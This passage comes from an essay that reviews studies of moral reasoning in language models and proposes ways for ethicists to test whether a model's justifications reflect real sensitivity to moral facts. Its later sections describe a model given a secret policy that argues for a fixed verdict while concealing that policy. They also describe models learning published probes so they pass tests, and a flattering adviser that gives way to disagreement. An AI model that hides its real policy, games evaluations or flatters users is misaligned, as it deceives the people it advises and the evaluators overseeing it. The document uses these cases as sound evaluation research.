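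The man behaved the same way in both versions, but his attitude differed, and some readers would also think worse of someone who refuses to consider that he might be wrong. Other added sentences were clearly relevant. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence of a pattern, so a value-sensitive adviser might change her verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changes of verdict in response to these sentences can't simply count as mistakes.

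### Explaining first

Most of the models' explanations in this study came after the verdict, so they could not have produced it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also asked for the explanation first for 100 of the original posts. This changed 22.8% of the verdicts and made the models more likely to assign fault to both people or to neither.

Moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt, while still asking for the verdict first, changed almost as many verdicts (22.5%) as asking for the explanation first. The change in verdicts therefore doesn't show that the models had thought about the case. The explanation may have influenced the verdict, or the models may be sensitive to any change in the prompt.

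These percentages also aren't comparable with the 7.5% for irrelevant edits, because the researchers chose the posts in this test so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, over half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. A sample with fewer of them will show more changes whatever the researchers do to the prompt.

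### Reconsideration in reasoning traces

In the part of their study closest to the full test, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined whether models that write a reasoning trace reconsidered their first impression, for example by checking it against the facts or trying another interpretation. Two raters read 100 traces and judged whether each contained any reconsideration. If so, they also judged whether it was substantive, meaning it could have changed the argument's direction, or only superficial hedging.

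The raters agreed very well on whether there was any reconsideration (Cohen's kappa 0.90) and nearly as well on whether it was substantive (0.77). The second result is encouraging for using people to judge reasoning, because that question requires more than spotting phrases like "but wait". However, the raters' agreement doesn't show that the reconsideration affected the verdict.

A language model then applied the raters' approach to 9,831 traces from three models. Reconsidering, which made the models appear thoughtful, went with less stable verdicts. When the models reconsidered under all three ways of asking about a case, their verdicts agreed across the three 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never reconsidered.

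But difficult cases could explain this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that when one model reconsidered a case, the others usually did too, which suggests that the case itself prompted the reconsideration. Difficult cases would also produce less stable verdicts. Reconsideration could then look harmful even if it helped, as in this invented example with 200 cases:

| | Stable verdicts with reconsideration | Stable verdicts without it |
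|---|---|---|
| 100 hard cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 100 easy cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All cases | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Reconsideration is associated with greater stability within both the hard and the easy cases, but with lower stability overall, because it happens mostly in the hard cases, where stability is lower. To rule out this effect of difficulty, researchers would have to compare traces about equally difficult cases.

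The published comparison also concerns only whether the models reconsidered at all. It would be more useful to know whether verdicts were more stable after substantive reconsideration than after superficial reconsideration, since a careful rater would draw that distinction. Even then, stability is only half of sensitivity, because the hospital lawyer would give the same verdict however the question was asked without being sensitive to the moral facts.

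### A bad smell before the dilemma

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used material that had nothing to do with the case. They selected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They placed a story before each moral question, often with the word "later" in between, and compared the model's answers with those it gave without the story.

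One set of questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action, but pleasant and neutral stories also made it behave worse. Compared with neutral stories, the largest effect of unpleasant ones on any model's answers to these questions was a little over 10 points. Much of Llama's decline therefore seems to have come from adding a story to the prompt, whatever its mood.

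The size of the effect varied a lot between tests. When Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, judged everyday actions, unpleasant stories made it over 15 points more likely than neutral ones to call an action wrong. Images shifted the average answers of the two models that saw them by less than two points. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect when it judged other people's behaviour in everyday situations or Reddit posts. The other three models had only three or four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their results may not generalize well to the systems people use for advice in late 2026.

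Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and the reason was sometimes visible in their traces. Qwen3 4B considered whether the user might be "in a bad mood" after an unpleasant experience with a roommate. It was apparently predicting what someone in that situation would do, rather than judging what they should do.

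An expert reading that trace could notice the mistake, so the trace gives her a clue to what caused the verdict. She would have no such clue if the model gave only a good reason for its answer. Shaw and colleagues used software to identify which moral values appeared in the models' short explanations of the Reddit posts, but they did not ask anyone to rate how well those explanations were argued.

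### Rising stakes and new wording

Libert and colleagues changed both kinds of fact. They tested nine models, most from late 2025 or 2026, in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a factory where chemicals are leaking, but its instructions say to wait for legal review before intervening. In another, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's customer asks what data the company collects, and the model can either answer directly or link to the privacy policy.

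For each job, the researchers wrote five levels of stakes and five paraphrases of each level. The price of the more expensive plan, for instance, rose from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times.

The models often responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. The verdicts moved back and forth substantially as the stakes rose in only five of the 27 combinations of model and job. But a model that ignores the stakes altogether would also get a perfect score on this measure, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate sensitivity.

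The same models also responded to wording. For one combination of job and stakes, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action varied by 99 percentage points between paraphrases. This was the largest difference among the 15 sets of paraphrases the model was given, but eight of the nine models had at least one set with a difference of more than 50 points. A model can therefore track an important fact and still be easily swayed by wording.

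Libert and colleagues also added facts that settled the conflict. In one version of the privacy case, the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had always favoured answering directly, and it sometimes still did so with these facts added. It chose the better option in about 72% of the settled privacy cases, compared with the 50% that always answering directly would have scored. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent when the conflict was open, but chose correctly every time once the facts settled it.

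A rater who saw one answer from each model in the open version might well prefer a firm, principled defence of transparency. The settled version shows that a model this firm can also fail to detect when the principle no longer applies, as with the hospital lawyer. Whether raters would have preferred Claude's answers is unknown, because Libert and colleagues scored only the models' actions, not their reasons.

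Success on one job also didn't predict success on another. For example, on a combined scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the privacy case. Even if a justification were a good sign of sensitivity in one kind of case, raters would need evidence from other kinds of cases before trusting the model with those.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons people and AI models chose for their moral answers. Three people from a pool of five answered each of 500 short moral questions, and seven models answered the same questions. For three of the five question types, people and models also chose their reasons from a list that included harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect.

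The best three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions, but their reasons matched less well. The researchers measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of reasons two respondents share divided by the number of different reasons they chose between them. If one person chooses harm and honesty and another chooses harm and respect, they share one reason out of three, for an overlap of 0.33.

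| | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the best three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models agree with people while appealing to different moral grounds. The table only modestly supports this, because two people's reasons overlapped hardly more than a person's and a model's did. The figures for a person and a model also include four weaker models. The similarity among the best models' reasons stands out more.

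The evidence is better for one type of question, where someone gives an excuse for not doing a duty. In one example, a driver is asked whether he should pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuse questions, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), and the models chose "morally wrong" in more than half of their answers.

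This difference could matter when a fact changes. If the driver had borrowed the car rather than stolen it, his excuse would be just as irrelevant to the toll. Someone who had rejected the excuse as irrelevant would reject it again, but someone who had objected to the theft might not. Machidon and colleagues didn't ask such follow-up questions, so we don't know whether the models' stated reasons would have predicted their next verdicts. If they did, that would be good evidence that the reasons played a part in the verdicts, even where people preferred different reasons.

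### Are people any steadier?

A common reply to results like these is that irrelevant details easily sway people too. Even professional philosophers judge trolley problems differently depending on the order in which they read them. If everyone is swayed this way, it seems unfair to call a model shallow for it.

To assess this reply, we would need people to judge the same altered cases as the models. A sixth study, *Crocodile Tears* by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, comes closest. In April 2025, the researchers gave four models a test that psychologists had already used with people. Some of the test's choices set a moral value against an ordinary one, such as safety at work against profit. Others set two moral values against each other, such as safety at work against protecting the environment. The rest involve only ordinary values, such as higher pay or a shorter commute.

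Each model took the test 15 times. Choosing between a moral value and an ordinary one was easy for the models, as it is for people, and they chose the moral value every time. A choice between two moral values is harder for people than a choice between two ordinary ones, but on average this was not true of the models. GPT-4o showed the human pattern in 13 of 15 attempts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only one.

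The comparison is limited because it uses human results from an earlier study and concerns the models' ratings of how difficult a choice was. A model can rate a choice as difficult even if its verdict doesn't depend on any particular fact. Hubbard and colleagues describe this as a minimal test that could show some sensitivity to moral values but not full moral sensitivity.

The other studies offer even less direct comparison:

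| Study | What the researchers scored in the reasons | What they changed in the cases | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* | Kohlberg stage | The whole dilemma | Percentages from earlier research |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Reconsideration, confidence of tone | Details, narration, persuasive sentences, prompts | None for changed verdicts |
| Shaw and colleagues | Moral values mentioned, for one set of cases | Irrelevant stories and images | Earlier experiments on other tasks |
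| Libert and colleagues | Nothing | Wording, stakes, facts that settle the conflict | None |
| Machidon and colleagues | Type of reason | Nothing | Three people per question |
| Hubbard and colleagues | Nothing | Type of value in conflict | Earlier results from the same test |

Some of the comparisons borrowed from other studies are doubtful. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Those experiments measured whether people helped a stranger, not how they judged a moral question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* bases its picture of human reasoning partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded whom people thought a self-driving car should spare but didn't classify their reasons by Kohlberg's stages.

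So the reply may be right, but these studies can't confirm it. The posts Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied would be a good place to start, because people on the forum already judge such conflicts. But each post appeared there in only one version, so researchers would have to show the original to some people and a rewritten version to others. They would also have to ask a third group to judge the original twice, because otherwise they might mistake ordinary changes of mind for effects of the wording.

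Comparing models with humans would help the nurse decide whether to ask a model or a colleague. If both changed their advice equally often for irrelevant reasons, the comparison would give her no reason to prefer the colleague. But it wouldn't make a well-written justification from either one better evidence of sensitivity to moral facts.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* treats variation in human reasoning as a strength, citing research in which people's reasoning shifts from one dilemma to another. It criticises models for varying too little, whereas Van Nuenen and Sachdeva criticise them for varying too much. Both criticisms could be fair, because a verdict should change with some facts and not with others. A person who reasons differently about the Heinz and trolley dilemmas may have noticed a morally important difference between them, or she may have reasoned poorly about one because she was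 having a bad day.

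## Which test designs would let experts tell the difference?

A rater who has only Texts B and C can't know which adviser would have listened if the father had asked not to be told. Researchers can help her by picking a case in which a shallow adviser is likely to write a worse text, or by showing her how an adviser answers more than one question.

Kilov and colleagues took the first route in a paper released in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They ran two experiments and made the morally relevant facts much harder to spot in the second.

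### Facts in plain view

The first experiment used 12 short scenarios from published collections. In one, a technology reviewer finds that a company's product is poor and possibly harmful, and must choose between criticising it publicly and keeping quiet. Six models answered all 12, and 22 people answered three each. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features of the case, divided 100 points between them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action, and said what else it would help to know.

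The researchers used each model's first answer, but picked the best of four to six human answers to each scenario, favouring those with the most extensive and persuasive justifications.

Then 590 lay assessors compared the answers in pairs. Each assessor saw one pair for each of five scenarios and said which author had done better on five skills. The questions used the word "participant" for every author, including the models.

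Kilov and colleagues summarised the choices as one number, β, for each model and skill, with the human answers fixed at zero. It translates into a probability:

chance that an assessor prefers the model to the human = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

GPT-4o's β for identifying relevant features was 0.33, so assessors would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time. The table lists every model that differed significantly from the lay human answers, with β converted the same way.

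| Skill | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | Better: GPT-4o (58%), o1 (56%), DeepSeek V3 (54%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (53%) | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41%), Gemini 1.5 Flash (45%), DeepSeek V3 (47%) |
| Weighting them | Better: GPT-4o (57%), o1 (56%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54%) | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (42%), Gemini 1.5 Flash (46%) |
| Giving reasons for them | Better: GPT-4o (54%) | None |
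| Reaching a clear conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 (55%) | None |
| Naming missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3 (55%), Llama 3.3 (55%), GPT-4o (54%), Gemini 1.5 Flash (54%) | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the hand-picked human answers on any skill, but the leads were small.

The assessors agreed more than chance would predict, but only modestly. On average, 72.4% of those who compared the same two answers on the same skill sided with the majority. Kilov and colleagues call this good consistency, and a simulation showed that it was above chance. But chance alone gives a high figure, because random votes in a small group rarely split evenly. The number of assessors implies about twelve per comparison, and if twelve people each toss a coin, the larger side contains 61% of them on average.

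The average majority was still higher than the small leads would suggest. If assessors had preferred one answer by 58% to 42% in every pair, it would have been only about 63%. They must have had stronger preferences about particular pairs, and the winner must have changed from one scenario to the next. A model's average rating is therefore a poor predictor of how its answer to the next case will compare with a person's.

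### Facts among the clutter

Kilov and colleagues suspected that the published scenarios made the task much easier for the models. Someone writing a dilemma leaves out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, so whatever remains is probably relevant. The writer also uses loaded words such as "steal" or "lie" and ends with a question about what to do. The scenarios might also have been in the models' training data.

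For the second experiment, the team therefore started from 351 unpublished stories. They picked 30, had GPT-4o remove the loaded language, and asked an independent moral philosopher to choose the best 12. The finished scenarios mix important facts with trivial ones. In one, a volunteer called Ethan visits a home to check whether it suits a rescue cat. It is a warm day after rain, a train passes and dogs bark. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He rejects the home and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The story never uses the word "neglect", so an adviser has to notice that the children may need help.

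This time 586 lay assessors compared the answers. As the table shows, three models scored below the lay human answers in identifying relevant features, and two of them also scored below in weighting them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped the most, from slightly ahead of people on both skills to clearly behind. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people on both.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard scenarios may make models look better at moral reasoning than they are. The second experiment supports this, but the clutter may not be the only cause of the drop. The scenarios, human answers and assessors were also new. In the first experiment, 69% of assessors lived in the United States or Canada, while 73% in the second lived in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it had edited the stories. A better comparison would present each scenario with and without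 the clutter and have the same group of people rate the answers to both versions.

The team also compared only one answer per author for each scenario, so each model's result is based on hundreds of comparisons but only 12 texts. A different 12 might have produced a different ranking. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

### The philosophers' answers

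The second experiment also used answers to the scenarios from nine of the 12 professional moral philosophers recruited. Lay assessors did not rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher or lower than the lay answers on any of the five skills. The philosophers had the highest estimate of any group for reaching clear conclusions, but even on that skill assessors would have preferred their answers only about 52% of the time.

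Kilov and colleagues infer that the lay participants reasoned about as well as the philosophers. That is possible, since the scenarios concern everyday problems such as whether to tell a friend about her partner's infidelity. The selection also favoured the lay group, because the researchers could choose from five or six lay answers per scenario but only three from philosophers.

Another explanation is that the philosophers reasoned better and the assessors didn't notice. Nobody with training in ethics rated the answers in either experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether an ethicist would have ranked them differently. Kilov and colleagues have published all the models' answers, so someone could test this with little extra work by adding the human answers and recruiting ethicists as raters.

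The team acknowledges that differences in style between the human and model answers may also have influenced the assessors. It suggests that future researchers have a model rephrase the human answers, or have people rephrase the models' answers.

### How rare these tests are

Snoswell and colleagues' survey of 69 papers shows how unusual the second experiment was. In 66 of the papers, researchers used cases that stayed the same throughout the test. In 23, they tested whether models could pick out and weigh the relevant facts, but often only indirectly, by changing a scenario and seeing whether the verdict changed. In 28, they checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Only three papers tested whether a model notices that it needs more information.

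Snoswell and colleagues counted only one paper, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), that gave models something like raw information, in which nobody had already picked out what matters. They compare the usual approach to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. They would prefer to test models on long recordings that nobody has trimmed to the key moment.

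Three of the five people who wrote *Discerning What Matters* also wrote the survey, so it isn't surprising that the survey recommends that kind of test. The survey's counts are also getting old, since its search ended in July 2025. The number of papers was doubling about every 14 months, by the survey's estimate, so there may now be twice as many. Several of the studies with altered cases, such as those by Libert and colleagues and by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, came out after that search.

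Raw material would also make the experts' work harder. An ethicist can check in two minutes whether Text B overlooks anything in the nurse's case, but she would have to watch a day of recordings from the ward before she could check advice based on them.

### A case that only looks like incest

Haas and colleagues propose to catch copied reasoning by using situations that a model is unlikely to have seen. Their main example, as Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes it, is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would raise his biological half-sibling. The usual objections to incest don't apply, although the case sounds like incest. Nobody has sex with a relative, and unless the mother is also related to the donor, the child has no raised risk of inherited disease from inbreeding.

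The donation involves real moral questions, such as what to tell the child and whether anyone in the family felt pressured to agree. A model that responds to the facts might raise them. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues instead describe a model that fails by rejecting the donation for reasons that fit only typical cases of incest.

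This kind of test could help expert raters a lot because it can make a hidden defect visible. In the donation case, a copied warning about inbreeding is wrong, and an ethicist can see this from a single answer.

But a model that approves of everything would also pass. Researchers would need a companion case where a standard objection does apply, such as one where the man secretly fathers the child in an affair with his son's wife. Haas and colleagues therefore call for confirmatory tests as well as adversarial ones.

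The hospital lawyer would also be hard to catch this way, because he could argue for his chosen verdict just as well in a case about sperm donation.

### Matched cases

To tell reasoned justification from shallow justification, researchers have to change the facts of a scenario and question the AI system again. Haas and colleagues suggest preparing a range of details for each scenario, some relevant and some not, and swapping them in and out. According to UAB Reporter, one of their examples is lying to a spouse. The lie is usually acceptable if it is part of planning a surprise party, but whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

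They also want researchers to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. For the nurse's case, each version should go to the adviser in a new conversation so that it can't compare the versions.

It isn't always obvious whether a detail is relevant. Freire and colleagues, summarising the roadmap, note that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations. Moving the father to a bed by the window shouldn't normally affect the advice, but it might if the patient in the next bed could overhear the conversation. An ethicist should therefore check each pair of cases before anyone uses it.

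Suppose researchers make ten changes to the nurse's case, five that should reverse the verdict and five that should not. The lawyer never changes his verdict, so he scores five out of ten. An adviser that reverses its verdict every time also scores five. Neither would pass a test that requires seven correct responses.

An erratic adviser might pass by luck. Suppose a value-sensitive system responds correctly to 80% of such probes and a shallow one to 50%, like someone tossing a coin. If the probes are independent, the chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 right is:

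P(at least 7 of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k = 7 to 10

Here p is the chance of a correct response to one probe, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k probes out of ten. The result is 88% for the value-sensitive system and 17% for the shallow one. The table shows how the gap grows with the number of probes.

| Test | Value-sensitive systems that pass | Shallow systems that pass |
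|---|---|---|
| 1 correct out of 1 | 80% | 50% |
| At least 7 out of 10 | 88% | 17% |
| At least 14 out of 20 | 91% | 6% |

The share of passing systems that are value-sensitive also depends on the base rate. If only 100 of 1,000 systems are value-sensitive, 88 of them will pass the ten-probe test, but so will about 155 of the 900 shallow ones. Only 36% of the systems that pass will be value-sensitive. That share is 15% with a single probe and 64% with 20 probes.

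The calculation also depends on the probes being independent. Ten versions of the nurse's case may all test the same habit. If a shallow system has learned a good rule about patients who ask for the truth, it could get all ten right and still fail with a whistleblower or an elderly customer. Libert and colleagues found large differences of this kind between jobs for the same model. Ten probes from different areas of life would therefore be better evidence than ten versions of one case.

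A computer can count how often a verdict changes, but experts are still useful for judging whether the reasons change with it. An adviser might correctly recommend silence once the father has said he doesn't want to know, but justify this by saying the news would upset his daughter. This new reason ignores the father's statement, which is the only fact that changed.

### Letting the rater ask questions

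Researchers could let the rater question the adviser directly instead of preparing all the probes in advance. An ethicist who suspects that Text C comes from a fixed policy could ask what the nurse should do if the father changes his mind. In the study by Meng and colleagues, one participant learned more by objecting to a model's argument than he could have from a finished answer.

The rater needs to challenge the verdict both with and without new evidence to tell a value-sensitive adviser, a lawyer and a flatterer apart. Haas and colleagues warn that a model may give in to a rebuttal even though its first answer was appropriate, or find the appropriate answer only after someone supplies the evidence for it. If the ethicist says only "I disagree", the value-sensitive adviser should keep its verdict, since she has given it no reason to change. If she adds that the father has asked not to be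 told, it should change its verdict. The lawyer would change in neither case, and the flatterer would probably change in both.

She also has to avoid giving away the answer. If she asks, "Wouldn't it matter if he preferred not to know?", the adviser can tell what she wants to hear. She would do better to describe the new situation plainly, among other details, and ask for advice again. She could also leave out an important fact from the start, such as whether the father is thinking clearly, and see whether the adviser asks about it.

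Follow-up questions make ratings harder to compare, because one ethicist may ask much better questions than another. A second group of ethicists could judge the adviser from the transcripts alone. If they judge as well as the skilled questioners did when reading those questioners' transcripts, but badly when reading the others, then accurate judgment depends mainly on asking good questions. Otherwise, it may depend on interpreting the answers.

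### Planted defects

All these designs are about the adviser, but a simpler one checks whether experts can see defects in a text at all. Someone writes a sound justification, then makes a copy that has a single flaw but is otherwise as similar as possible. Because the researchers know which text has the flaw, they can score the experts' answers as right or wrong.

For example, these two passages could each appear in a text that recommends telling the father:

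> His daughter may be right that the news will hurt him. That is a reason to tell him gently, but not a reason to stay silent, because he asked.

> His daughter may be right that the news will hurt him, and that is a reason to take her wish seriously. The fact that he asked also matters.

Both texts are 27 words long, mention the same two considerations and have the same tone, but only the first weighs the considerations against each other. A rater who consistently prefers it can't be relying on length, vocabulary or the verdict. By contrast, the low-quality texts that experts wrote for MoReBench had many faults that were easy to find.

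Researchers could plant other flaws in the same way. A text might apply a principle to a situation it doesn't cover, leave out a fact the nurse mentioned, or reach a conclusion that its reasons don't support. Researchers could find out which flaws ethicists notice more often than lay readers do. They could also add pairs of texts that differ only in polish, to see how much style affects each group's ratings.

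This design tests only for visible defects, because a writer can't plant a hidden defect by changing the words. To create one, researchers have to control the adviser.

### A decisive study

Researchers could create hidden defects by giving a language model a secret policy. For each case, one version of the model would answer normally. They would instruct another version to recommend a particular action whatever the facts, give the best ethical reasons for it, and never mention the policy. In the nurse's case, this second version would act as the hospital lawyer. Because the same model writes both answers, their styles should be similar.

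Both versions of five models would answer 58 new cases, which gives 290 pairs of answers. The normal version of each model would first have to pass a test of at least 20 matched cases from several areas of life, and the raters would never see those cases. The researchers would keep only pairs in which both answers reach the same verdict, replace the rest, and edit the answers to the same length. They would also prepare 290 pairs in which they plant a visible defect in one text.

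The study would need 29 ethicists as raters, each with a doctorate in moral philosophy or several years of work in clinical ethics. This is realistic, since MoReBench recruited 53 experts. An equal number of lay readers would do the same tasks.

Each rater would judge ten pairs of texts in each of three conditions and never see the same pair twice. In the first condition, she reads both texts and says which one has a visible defect planted in it. In the second, she reads one text from each of two versions of a model and says which version would change its verdict if the important facts changed. The third is the same as the second, except that she can ask each version three questions before she answers.

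The study would be blinded. Raters would not know who or what wrote the texts, and editors would not know which version had written which answer. Raters would not learn whether they had been right until the study was over.

**Outcome.** The main measure would be the share of pairs that the ethicists judge correctly in each condition. Guessing would give 50%.

**Size.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 194 independent judgements per condition:

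n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

About 111 correct answers out of 194 would rule out guessing. But judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, since some raters will be better than others. If each rater makes ten judgements and the correlation between them is 0.05, the number of judgements required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 194 to about 281. A study with 29 raters would have 290.

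Suppose the ethicists find most of the visible defects, do no better than chance at identifying the right adviser from the finished texts, and identify the right adviser 70% of the time after asking questions. This would mean that they judge texts well but need more than one text to judge an adviser. A study of this size could detect an improvement from 50% to about 64% between the second and third conditions.

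If the ethicists also missed the visible defects, their failure in the second condition would mean less, because they might just have been careless or unsuited to the task. Success in the second condition would be more surprising, because a single text can reveal only so much. It would suggest that the secret policy had left traces in the writing, and the researchers could then look for what the ethicists had noticed.

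A result near 50% wouldn't prove that ethicists can't detect the policy at all. With 194 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 57%, so a true accuracy of 55% would still be possible. Ruling that out would take several times as many judgements.

The artificial lawyer follows an explicit policy, so it might also write more one-sidedly than a model that learned a shallow habit in training. If so, ethicists could do better in this study than they would with ordinary models, and researchers would have to repeat it with models that fail matched cases without secret instructions.

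### Could models learn the probes?

Once researchers publish a test, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. The sperm-donation case is already a weak test for future models because *Nature* and the trade press have described it and explained the right way to think about it.

Researchers can keep their cases private or write new ones for every test. Snoswell and colleagues found that a few teams already use programs to generate new dilemmas. But new cases help less if they follow an old pattern. A model could learn that when a test includes two nearly identical versions of a scenario, they usually differ in the patient's wishes. It could then change its verdict whenever those wishes change, even when they shouldn't decide the matter.

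Learning from probes can be legitimate, just as medical students improve by practising on varied cases. If a model trains on thousands of matched cases and then responds correctly to relevant facts in areas the training didn't cover, it has become more value-sensitive, at least in its behaviour. The test should therefore include areas as far as possible from the training data. Outside researchers often can't check how far these areas are from the training data, because developers rarely publish everything they train on.

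### Who decides which facts are relevant?

To use matched cases, someone must decide which facts should change the verdict, and experts may disagree. Suppose the father comes from a community in which relatives usually hear bad news first. One ethicist may see this as evidence of what he wants and give the daughter's wish more weight. Another may think it makes no difference, because the father himself asked. An adviser that changes its verdict because of this fact would look value-sensitive to the first ethicist and erratic to the second.

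Haas and colleagues recognise that moral norms vary between cultures. According to UAB Reporter, they think the world may eventually need a joint effort to develop tests for different cultures. In the Stanford notes by Moore and Gottlieb, a student asks how anyone would define a culturally acceptable range of answers, and what to do when people disagree about it.

The safest solution is to use only facts that ethicists with rival theories agree are decisive or agree are irrelevant. But cases built on such facts are likely to be the easiest, such as a patient who clearly says he doesn't want to know. Strong models might get nearly all of these cases right, and the test would then no longer distinguish between those models.

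Another option is to judge an adviser by the standards of a particular theory. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want ethicists to write down which principles each major theory endorses and how those principles apply, so that researchers can check whether a verdict follows from a theory and the facts of the case. They also point out that current tests cover only the features their designers thought of. Raters' questions can partly make up for this, because 29 ethicists will think of more possibilities than the person who wrote the case.

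Researchers can also test whether an adviser's verdict depends on the reasons it gives. If it says that the nurse should tell the father because he asked, they can remove his question and see whether the verdict changes, or at least becomes less certain. If it appeals to his need to settle a debt, they can rewrite the case so that he has no debts. The raters don't have to agree on whether these reasons are good, only on what the adviser wrote. Text C would fail, because its author recommends disclosure even when the father has asked not to be told.

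An adviser with terrible reasons could still pass. If it recommends telling the father because he was born on a Tuesday, and changes its verdict when his day of birth is changed to Wednesday, its reasons do determine its verdicts. Ethicists would still have to read the justification and recognise that the day of his birth is irrelevant to whether he should be told.
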